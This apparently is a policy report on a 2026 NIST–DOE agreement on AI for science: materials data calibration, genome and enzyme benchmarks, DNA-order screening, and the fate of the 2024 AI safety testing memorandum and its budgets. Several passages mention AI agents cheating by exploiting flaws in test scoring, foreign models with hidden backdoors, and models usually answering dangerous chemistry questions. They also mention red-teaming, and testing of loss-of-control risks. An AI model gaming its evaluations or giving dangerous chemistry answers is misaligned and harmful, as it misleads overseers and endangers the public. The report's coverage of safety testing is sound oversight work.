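Even a small instrument error can cause errors in a model trained on the data. If a sample sits a tenth of a millimetre out of place in an ordinary X-ray instrument, the measured spacing of its atoms is off by about 0.18% at a typical angle. In an alloy whose spacing changes by 5% from one end of its composition range to the other, that error looks like a change in composition of almost four percentage points, or nearly four steps in the example with steps of 1%.

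Averaging more measurements from the same instrument tends to cancel random errors, but it would not correct a misalignment, which makes the instrument wrong in the same direction every time. Combining data from several laboratories can make the problem worse. If one laboratory measured mostly nickel-rich alloys and another mostly nickel-poor ones, a model trained on the combined data could learn the difference between their instruments as an effect of nickel.

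Autonomous laboratories are especially vulnerable to measurement errors because they search for extreme values. If a detector drifts and starts to read too high, the algorithm will wrongly treat the next few samples as promising and search for similar materials. Regularly measuring a sample with known properties would reveal the drift.

NIST sells more than a thousand reference materials, some of them for calibrating instruments. One is a silicon powder whose atomic spacing NIST has measured to better than one part in 10,000. A laboratory puts the powder in its X-ray instrument, compares the result with NIST's certificate and corrects for the difference. Another powder, lanthanum hexaboride, also shows how much the instrument blurs the signal. A robot could run such a check every night, and the software could store the result with that day's data, which would be much harder to correct later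 without a record of the calibration.

NIST's databases provide a similar check on calculations. The agency has long worked with the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of experimentally determined structures. In 2017, NIST launched JARVIS, which combines calculated properties of tens of thousands of materials with public rankings of the methods used to predict those properties. CAMEO's developers used the crystal structure database and AFLOW, a collection of calculated materials data based at Duke University, when they tested their system.

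DOE's main strength is its calculated data and the means to produce more. The Materials Project and two similar university databases each list on the order of 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable, but the databases often conflict. Di Gianluca and colleagues found more than one database entry for 31 of their targets, and 14 of those were stable according to one database and unstable according to another. For two compounds, the calculated energies differed so much that at least one database had to be wrong.

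Even the records of existing compounds are incomplete. A compound of yttrium, tin and copper is in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but the Materials Project labels it "theoretical". The Florida team made it and later found that other researchers had already reported it. A model trained on that label would wrongly classify the compound as never having been made.

Linking NIST's experimental records to DOE's calculations would be a useful and fairly cheap joint project. The agencies could correct labels like this one and publish a set of compounds that developers could use to test their models. The set should also include failed syntheses. Chemists seldom publish these, so training data contains many examples of materials that form and few of materials that do not.

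### Genomes, cells and enzymes

Biology has the same problem with measurements, but living things vary more than alloys. NIST's best-known effort to address it is Genome in a Bottle, which it started with outside partners in 2012. NIST supplies DNA from a few people whose genomes scientists have sequenced many times with different technologies. A laboratory can sequence the same DNA and compare its results with NIST's list of genetic variants to see how many it missed and how many it reported by mistake.

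Small error rates matter because a person's genome differs from the standard human sequence in four or five million places. A method that is 99.9% accurate would still get 4,000 to 5,000 of them wrong.

Google has already used Genome in a Bottle samples to train DeepVariant, a neural network that finds variants in raw sequencing data. But a benchmark can overstate a model's accuracy. Early versions of the Genome in a Bottle benchmark left out many repetitive parts of the genome because scientists could not yet sequence them reliably, so a high score was little evidence of how well a model performed there. NIST and its partners have since added many of these regions.

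The DOE Office of Science's biological research is mainly about microbes and plants, so human genomes are of limited use to it. NIST's bacterial DNA standards and its methods for measuring cells are more relevant to this work.

Even counting cells is difficult, because cells clump together and instruments mistake debris for cells or miss some of them. A laboratory usually does not know the true number, so it cannot check its count directly. NIST scientists helped develop an international standard that partly avoids this problem. A laboratory dilutes a sample in several known steps and checks that the count falls in proportion. If a sample at half strength gives 70% of the original count, something is wrong with the method. The test cannot detect an error that changes every count by the same proportion, such as always missing a tenth of the cells.

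Better counts would help AI because laboratories often report the growth or brightness of cells in arbitrary units that depend on the instrument, which makes the data hard to combine for a model. DOE's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with the company Ginkgo Bioworks on an autonomous laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen, according to IFP. If the autonomous laboratory reported its results in NIST's calibrated units, other laboratories could also use the data to train models.

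NIST's most direct contribution to AI in biotechnology may be its tests of designed enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and industry uses them to make products such as detergents, fuels and medicines. AI can quickly propose thousands of new versions, but someone has to make them and test whether they work.

NIST worked with Harvard Medical School and the nonprofit Align Foundation to measure the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants designed by seven AI models, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Models that used the protein's three-dimensional structure performed best overall. In a separate project, NIST and its partners took just over two months to test about 40,000 variants designed by the company Profluent Bio.

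These tests are necessary because a design that looks right on a computer may still fail. In an earlier study with Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, NIST found that AI-designed versions of harmless proteins did not necessarily work like the originals, even when their predicted structures were nearly the same. Predicted materials pose a similar problem, but biologists can test tens of thousands of enzymes together, while the Florida team tested 34 compounds. AI developers can therefore learn from failed enzyme designs much sooner than from failed materials.

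DOE could supply computing for the design models, and its Joint Genome Institute in Berkeley already makes DNA for outside researchers. NIST could measure the resulting enzymes. The agreement's biotechnology work could start with a project like this, because each agency would mostly be doing what it already does well.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is meant to stop anyone from obtaining the genes of a dangerous virus or toxin without a legitimate reason. The company checks whether an order resembles a *sequence of concern*, and if it does, staff find out who the customer is and why they need the DNA. NIST's task under the Mission is to define how to verify this screening.

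Companies have to agree on which sequences they are screening for. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared several screening tools and found that many disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern or from differences in the tools' methods. A shared definition and test would allow fair comparisons between companies.

NIST has run a monthly test since August 2025 with MITRE and two nonprofits, IBBIS and SecureDNA. Each company receives 1,000 sequences and decides which to flag. The organisers score 400 of them, half dangerous and half harmless, and NIST receives the results without the companies' names. To pass, a company must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classify more than 75% of the scored sequences correctly. In July 2026, the median company flagged 96.75% of the dangerous ones, and median accuracy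 was 97.88%.

The pass mark puts catching dangerous sequences ahead of avoiding false alarms. A company that caught every dangerous sequence could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and still pass. The high median accuracy suggests that most participants do much better. The results cover only participating companies, and others may well have weaker screening.

The test also covers only the first stage of screening. A company can recognise a dangerous sequence and still make a poor decision about the customer. NIST has worked with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit, on standards for the wider process, and has contributed to international standards for companies that make DNA.

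NIST cannot require any company to take the test, and federal policy on screening is unsettled. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement for researchers with federal funding. ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness agency, says in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the White House set out that requirement in April 2024, and that researchers who wanted federal life sciences funding had to buy from companies that followed the framework.

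In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. ASPR had still not posted a new version in September 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Some proposals would give NIST's work more force. EBRC (2025) recommended that, starting in January 2026, federally funded researchers buy only from companies that had passed an independent test of their basic screening. In June 2026, a group of scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). EBRC's proposal would mainly affect companies that sell to federally funded researchers, while a law could cover every supplier in the country. In either case, the government would need a reliable test, and NIST already has one for the first stage.

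## How does it relate to the 2024 agreement on AI safety?

DOE and NIST agreed in 2024 to test whether AI models could help people cause serious harm, and in 2026 to use AI for research. The newer agreement does not appear to replace the older one, which probably remains in force until August 2029. NIST still tests models and publishes testing methods, but its testing centre has lost leaders and influence, and the White House has put security agencies in charge of some of the most sensitive tests.

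### What the agencies planned in 2024

The 2024 memorandum followed Executive Order 14110, in which President Joe Biden told the Commerce and Energy departments to cooperate on facilities for testing AI. Commerce had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and improve testing methods. DOE had nuclear weapons scientists, supercomputers and secure buildings.

The Department of Energy and NIST divided the tests by subject and by secrecy.

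| Threat | DOE's part | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Leads classified and unclassified tests | None specified |
| Chemical and biological | Carries out classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyberattacks, autonomous AI and loss of human control | None specified | Leads unclassified tests |

DOE's lead on nuclear threats makes sense because US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Evaluators can't judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a bomb unless they know the right answer, and few people outside DOE's weapons programme do.

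NIST would negotiate with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both agencies. A week after its director signed the memorandum, the institute announced its first agreements with developers, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, would let the institute test the companies' major new models before and after release.

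The two departments took 69 days to announce the memorandum instead of the planned 30. If the 2026 announcement took as long, DOE and NIST could have signed that agreement in late May.

The departments' 2024 statements are nearly identical, but each department presented itself as the one providing expertise. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) describes the national laboratories as helping NIST, while the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding* describes NIST as helping the laboratories. Both statements list critical infrastructure and energy security among the risks to study. The memorandum itself mentions neither, but its tests for cyber threats could cover them, for example by measuring whether a model can help an attacker take over the software that runs an electrical substation.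 The agencies do not appear to have published results from any joint test of this kind.

#### Privacy-enhancing methods

The agencies also planned to work on ways to analyse sensitive data without exposing the people or companies behind it. NIST's main task was to write guidelines for checking claims of *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to results. DOE was to develop and test privacy methods for scientific uses.

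A method has differential privacy at level ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in a medical dataset. If ε is 0.1, a published result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. If ε is 5, it could raise it to 99.3%. A company could truthfully claim differential privacy in both cases, so a buyer needs to know ε and whether the software achieves it.

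NIST continued at least this part of the work after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and published the final guidelines that March.

### Is the 2024 memorandum still in force?

The 2024 agreement is probably still in force. Its five-year term runs to 22 August 2029, and neither agency has announced a withdrawal. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not end it, because the agencies had based it on their permanent powers under existing laws.

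A second presidential document behind the cooperation is also no longer in force. NSM-25, a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute a hub for the government's work on AI safety. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

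The 2024 agreement may therefore be valid but little used. It named Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, as NIST's coordinator. She left in February 2025, and NIST has not publicly named a replacement for that role. Bennet mentioned the 2024 memorandum in an August 2026 article on the new one and did not suggest that it had ended. That mention is weak evidence that anyone still relies on the 2024 memorandum, and the continuing work is better evidence.

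### What happened to the joint testing

In November 2024, the institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), its members included DOE, the defence, homeland security and health departments, and ten national laboratories. Three of the ten are the nuclear weapons laboratories, and five belong to the Office of Science. The members planned to develop tests together and carry out *red-teaming*, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously.

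Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. TRAINS continued after this change too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that evaluators from across the government still gave regular feedback through the group.

The same announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could measure what a model might do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

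The public knows little about most of these tests. The models named in NIST's list of the centre's publications are mainly Chinese, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The secrecy is understandable, since companies may share unreleased models only if the results stay private. But it means outsiders cannot judge most of the work.

Some results on chemistry are public. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with the centre about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to make a particular molecule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's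 researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The best-known public example of DOE's work on nuclear risks from AI came from the NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency. In August 2025, the agency and Anthropic announced a filter that distinguished worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy in early tests. They described the work as a direct partnership, so DOE does not always work with AI companies through NIST.

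#### A narrower remit and a new name

The centre's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, after the administration decided to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

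The change in the centre's remit matters more. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The 2024 memorandum also covered AI that acts autonomously or escapes human control. The new list leaves these out, although the centre could still study them. Its new tasks include checking foreign AI for hidden backdoors and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

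It is still supposed to coordinate its testing with DOE.

### The two agreements compared

| | 2024 memorandum | 2026 agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's side | The whole department, including the NNSA | The Office of Science |
| NIST's side | The AI Safety Institute, its consortium and NIST's laboratories | NIST as a whole, with CAISI not mentioned |
| Role of AI | The thing to test | A tool for research |
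| Subjects | Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, loss of control, privacy | Biotechnology, quantum science, materials |
| Role of AI developers | Provide models for testing | None stated |
| Presidential order behind it | Executive Order 14110, revoked | Executive Order 14363, in force |

The agreements overlap most in biology. A model that helps design better industrial enzymes might also help design toxins, so a joint biotechnology project could need both kinds of expertise.

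The 2024 memorandum also covered AI for science to some extent. DOE was to write versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI's risks, for fields it knows well, including "scientific AI". The agencies could use this part of the memorandum to manage the risks of models they build for the Genesis Mission.

NIST and DOE could instead have added research to the 2024 memorandum, which let either side propose new subjects and the other accept them in writing. A separate agreement suits the Office of Science, which has no reason to involve the NNSA in most work on quantum devices or alloys. The administration may also have preferred a document that didn't mention Biden. Neither explanation implies that NIST is giving up testing.

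### Is NIST moving from testing AI to promoting it?

NIST did not mention CAISI or the testing of AI models when it announced the 2026 agreement, even though Arvind Raman, the official it quoted, was running both NIST and CAISI at the time.

One view is that NIST is shifting its attention from testing AI to promoting it. The centre's names fit this view, since "safety" disappeared in 2025 and "advancing innovation" appeared in 2026. The other view is that NIST is doing both, and AI for science needs the same measurement methods as AI safety. NIST presented the work this way in December 2025, when it described CAISI's testing in the same announcement as the two MITRE centres.

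#### Staffing

CAISI's staffing is the best evidence that testing has become less of a priority. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites press reports that the White House forced out director Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026. Fall's appointment was meant to be temporary, but Raman has had to run the centre alongside the rest of NIST since Fall left.

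In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A month later, two unnamed former officials said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

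A centre that reports to the White House may have both more say in policy and less freedom to publish bad news about American companies. Either way, these events suggest that the administration wants more control over testing, not that it has lost interest in it.

#### Budgets

Funding does not show a clear shift from testing AI models to developing AI agents. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. NIST awarded $20 million to the two MITRE centres to develop AI agents for factories and utilities. If MITRE spends the award over two years, NIST will spend about as much each year on these agents as on testing the world's most advanced models. But there is no evidence that NIST took the money from testing.

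A better criticism is that the testing budget has stayed the same while AI has advanced enormously. ABC News put it at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart. Congress may increase it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the committee had a better idea of what the centre needs. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

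#### Published work

NIST's publications are the strongest evidence that testing continues. Early in 2026, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on how to test language models and agents with standard sets of questions. In July, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On 7 August, three days after announcing the agreement with DOE, NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

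However, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI models over the summer, and members of Congress began asking why in August. ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. By early December, NIST had listed new publications, including an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. NIST does not appear to have explained the pause.

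### Does AI for science need the same methods?

The 2026 agreement relates in large part to the 2024 agreement on AI safety. The draft on dangerous help concerns *uplift*, the difference AI makes to what a person can do. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the AI.

Suppose 100 beginners use AI to attempt a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon, and another 100 attempt it without AI. If 20 people succeed with AI and 10 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to near 20 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin falls to about 5 points.

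The Genesis Mission needs the same kind of experiment. To learn whether AI makes materials scientists more productive, officials can compare similar teams with and without it, though they will face the same problem with small groups. They would learn little from comparing teams that chose for themselves whether to use AI, because the teams that chose it may also have better equipment or easier problems.

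Secret test data are also useful for both purposes. A model trained on a test's answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. NIST keeps its test data private for this reason, and the A-Lab team had to remove one of its reported successes because the compound was in its software's training data. AI agents can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in a test's scoring system or a faulty sensor in an autonomous laboratory.

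Scientists test how reliable a model usually is, while safety evaluators test for the worst a determined user could do with it. A model that gives a correct recipe for a nerve agent once in 50 attempts is useless as a chemistry assistant but still dangerous. The shared methods are a good reason for NIST to do both kinds of testing, but good tests of scientific AI would not show that a model is safe.

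### Where the sensitive tests are going

The government may be testing AI more but relying less on NIST, a possibility that the debate over promotion and testing overlooks. Klare (2026) argued in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that two presidential directives in June 2026 marked a more cautious approach to advanced AI. Neither directive gave CAISI a leading role.

The first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to need special handling. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST is only one of the bodies the three agencies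 must consult. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The second directive, NSPM-11, gives the Commerce Department no tasks. It directs DOE to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, join company partnerships that may include red-teaming, and help plan a test range for AI.

DOE could take on more of the testing. In June 2026, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* said that if CAISI's role shrinks, the national laboratories could plausibly do some of it because they have the scientists, experience and secure facilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in 2025 that DOE was one place that could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

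NIST's new agreement would be of limited help in that case. The Office of Science could contribute biologists, chemists and computing, but the nuclear weapons laboratories answer to the NNSA. The 2024 memorandum would be more useful because it covers both parts of DOE and already divides the tests between the agencies.

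## Who pays, and what computing, data and staff are there to share?

NIST announced no new money with the agreement, and neither agency has published a budget for joint work, so each will probably have to pay for its part from existing funds. The sums announced for the Genesis Mission run to billions of dollars, but much of DOE's spending comes from existing research budgets, and much of what companies have promised is computing and access to AI models. The Office of Science could share some of the world's largest supercomputers. NIST could share unusually reliable data, but would have to prepare them before a model could use them.

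### The headline sums

The sums officials have announced overlap, cover different periods and mix cash with services, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

| Sum | Announced | What it covers | How much is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $320 million | December 2025 | First awards, largely to national laboratories, for the Platform and scientific AI models | Partly from a 2025 budget law, partly from other DOE funds |
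| $293 million | March 2026 | A funding call for research teams | Mostly existing DOE budgets |
| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies | Unclear, and some of it depends on 2027 budgets |
| More than $800 million | July 2026 | Support from companies and other partners | Computing, models and expertise, with some cash |
| $159 million | October 2026 | Twelve larger research projects | DOE has not named the source |

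DOE's own money is the easiest to trace. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), the department attributed the December awards to the 2025 tax and budget law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut, and to "other DOE appropriations". IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Most of the remaining money came from DOE's regular annual budget, including funds for work the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds.

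The December awards and the March call together came to about $613 million. Even if DOE spent all $265 million from the 2025 law on them, the remaining $348 million, or 57%, must have come from other DOE funds. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote that the Mission did not launch with additional funding and that the March call was not new investment. This seems right, since Congress passed the 2025 law more than four months before Trump launched the Mission.

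The $5 billion is much harder to trace. The White House listed research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities as the agencies' contributions, but it did not break the total down by agency or say whether it put a cash value on the datasets and facilities. The sums that individual agencies have named add up to about $2.35 billion, less than half the total. The Defense Department accounts for about $1.5 billion of that and NSF for $500 million. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports more than $250 million from DOE and an estimate of over $100 million from NASA over the next few years. The health department and other agencies may account for the rest of the $5 billion.

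The Defense Department's part of this money includes $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, which the department announced before Congress had passed a budget for that year. If the White House counted NIST's $20 million award to MITRE, the award would make up 0.4% of the $5 billion.

The partners' support is also a mixture. The Department of Energy listed computing credits, cloud infrastructure, AI models, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but did not say how much of the $800 million was cash. Google's part was $40 million in cloud credits and AI *tokens*, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. By November, industry had promised a combined $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Over the same period, the Mission's consortium grew from about 40 outside organisations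 to about 70.

Such gifts can be valuable, but their stated worth depends on the giver's prices. Computing time with a list price of $40 million costs the company less than that to provide, and DOE would not necessarily have bought it. Credits also cover only some research costs. A NIST team could use them to run a model that suggests new alloys, but not to pay a technician to make the samples.

### How many projects are there?

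Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that DOE selected in July 2026, national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). These four groups account for all 278, so NIST does not appear to lead any. It could still be among the 14 participants that DOE classed only as "other institutions". DOE also warned in the announcement that selection did not commit it to pay, because each team still had to negotiate its award.

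In October DOE added 12 Phase II projects and six Phase I projects. Those additions should bring the total to 296, but DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives 297. DOE has not explained the extra project, which it may have added between the two announcements.

Phase I grants give teams $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that an idea works. Phase II is for large teams that combine national laboratories, industry and universities or other nonprofits. The 12 Phase II awards in October average about $13 million each.

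Most of the July projects must be small, and most so far are trials. The largest, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years, which AIP put at about a fifth of the total. That leaves roughly $240 million for the other 277, an average of a little under $900,000.

The awards also exceed the $293 million DOE first offered in its March call, totaling more than $400 million across the two rounds if the July projects cost at least $250 million. DOE may be counting money from future years, since multiyear awards often depend partly on later budgets.

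### Does the Mission take money from other research?

Many scientists believe that DOE is paying for the Mission by cutting other grants. In April 2026, the Biophysical Society warned its members in *BPS in the Beltway* that DOE would redirect about 10% of existing research budgets in the Office of Science. In the blog post *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, Granted AI, which sells software for grant applications, put the shift at nearly 10% of the Office's entire $8.4 billion budget.

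The second version can't be right for the March call. Ten per cent of $8.4 billion is $840 million, but the call offered $293 million, or 3.5%. The Biophysical Society's version is plausible, because $293 million is 10% of about $2.9 billion, and the Office spends much of its budget on building and running facilities. The Office's own contribution was probably a little smaller, since the Department of Energy listed five of its other offices as partners in the call.

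DOE officials answered that researchers might get some of the money back through Mission awards. The July results partly support them, since universities lead 60% of the projects. But a nine-month grant for an AI project is a poor replacement for the three years of support in a typical DOE grant, and a physicist who has little use for AI may get nothing back. Competition was also intense. Gil told Axios that the call drew about two and a half times as many applications as the next largest in DOE's history.

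The rising cost of running large facilities also puts pressure on grants by leaving less for research, according to the Biophysical Society. Granted AI reported that nuclear physics grants had fallen by 18%, or about $43 million, to $196 million, but that figure does not separate the effect of facility costs from that of the Mission. The Office continues to fund other work, including $96 million for 67 early-career scientists announced in October, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

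In an interview that Zhang published on 20 November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission. In Wilkinson's article three days later, he said the Mission was "limited by funding" and needed more investment to reach the scale it should have.

Whether this counts as diversion depends partly on what the word means. The money still pays for DOE research, much of it at the same universities and laboratories. But the Mission began with little money of its own and the Office's budget has barely grown, so the critics are right that hundreds of new AI awards must leave less for everything else. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much each field has lost.

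Critics have also raised wider concerns about cuts at other agencies. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, argued that the Mission should be one part of federal research and cannot replace the work of agencies such as NSF (Tech Policy Press, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Representative Deborah Ross warned that cuts to science would undermine the Mission (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). On the day of the July summit, Kratsios acknowledged that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

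### The agencies' budgets and staff

The administration has twice proposed large cuts to both agencies. Congress rejected the first set and has not yet decided on the second.

| Agency | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Office of Science | $8.24 billion | $7.09 billion | $8.25 billion to $8.4 billion | $7.14 billion |
| NIST | About $1.16 billion | About $0.83 billion | About $1.18 billion | About $0.85 billion |

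The first two figures for the DOE Office of Science come from its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Sources differ on how much Congress provided for 2026. Griffin (2026) gave $8.4 billion, while DOE's later budget request used $8.25 billion. The lower figure fits better with *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), which described the 2027 request of $7.14 billion as a 13% cut.

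NIST's last two figures are estimates based on the proposed cuts. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) put the total cut at 28%, with $115 million from research, $175 million from services to industry and $41 million from construction. These cuts total $331 million, which implies a starting budget of about $1.18 billion. Other published totals can be higher because members of Congress often add money for particular buildings and projects outside the agency.

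NIST's budget is about a seventh of the DOE Office of Science's, so a joint project that is small for the Office could be a serious commitment for NIST. The proposed cut to NIST's research alone is nearly six times the size of the MITRE award.

Zhang reported proposed cuts to the Office of Science of 54% for biological and environmental research, 20% for materials and chemistry, and only 1% for computing. Much of the 54% cut would fall on climate and environmental science, so biotechnology might lose a smaller share. DOE could still have plenty of computers for the agreement's work on materials but fewer scientists to use them.

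Staff are harder to share than computers. In its 2026 budget request, DOE estimated that the Office supports over 22,000 researchers; a year later, it estimated over 21,000. Most work for universities and laboratory contractors, so a memorandum with NIST cannot assign them to new projects. The Office's own administration, including the federal staff who choose and manage grants, cost $227 million in fiscal 2025, less than 3% of its budget.

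NIST employed about 3,400 people before the federal staff cuts of 2025, and several hundred have since left. Neither agency has announced how many people will work on the agreement or who will coordinate it. Hal Finkel and Bindu Nair are likely contacts at DOE. In April 2026, Finkel led the Office's computing programme, Nair led its materials and chemistry programme, and both led key parts of the Mission.

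The Mission's management may also move to a different DOE office. In November 2025, DOE created an Office of AI and Quantum, and Cho reported that scientists feared it would take programmes from the Office of Science. DOE had announced no such transfers by April, but its 2027 budget request would make the new office responsible for coordinating the Mission. NIST could then have an agreement with the Office of Science while the new office set the Mission's priorities.

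### Will Congress pay for the Mission?

The administration requested $1.2 billion for the Office of AI and Quantum in fiscal 2027, mainly for three AI supercomputers and work on quantum computing. According to Zhang, the administration wanted to take this money from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects in the 2021 infrastructure law.

Both chambers rejected the request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee instead published a draft bill and explanatory statement that would let DOE spend up to about $467.8 million on Mission work across three of its offices. This ceiling would not necessarily add anything to the department's budget. It could reassure scientists who worry about their grants, though DOE could still move money to the Mission up to the limit.

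Congress has not yet passed a final budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December 2026. Temporary funding laws usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so a further delay in passing the budget would be a particular problem for this agreement, whose projects have yet to begin.

Gil is also still seeking a law to establish the Mission. In June he told Axios he was having "very active discussions" in both the House and the Senate, but did not name a bill. In November he told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress, and that a decade-long effort could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

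Besides protecting the Mission from a future president, such a law could define DOE's role, give other agencies firm duties and require regular reports. It could also authorise spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate budget bills.

A DOE programme of this kind has some bipartisan support. The Biden administration proposed a similar one, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which never got beyond planning. A 2024 bill from senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski would have established it but did not pass. IFP advised DOE to choose a few measurable goals for the Mission, and Congress to provide more money once DOE had chosen them. The list of challenges has been longer since July, which makes this advice harder to follow.

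### The Platform so far

The Department of Energy (DOE) is building the Genesis Mission Platform by connecting what its laboratories already own and adding new computers and software, although DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes it as a single system. Slides from a training course hosted by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) divide the Mission's technical work among five teams, and three of them, for infrastructure, data and models, are building the Platform.

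Researchers reach much of this computing and data through the American Science Cloud, which connects AI models, datasets, workflows and computers across the laboratories. DOE had announced $40 million for the Cloud by April 2026, an eighth of the December awards.

GovCIO Media & Research reported that the first funding round gives 342 organisations access to the Cloud. DOE gave the same number for the institutions taking part in the 278 July projects: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofits and 14 others. The 342 therefore seem to be organisations entitled to access because they belong to a project, and far fewer may have used the Cloud.

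#### The computers

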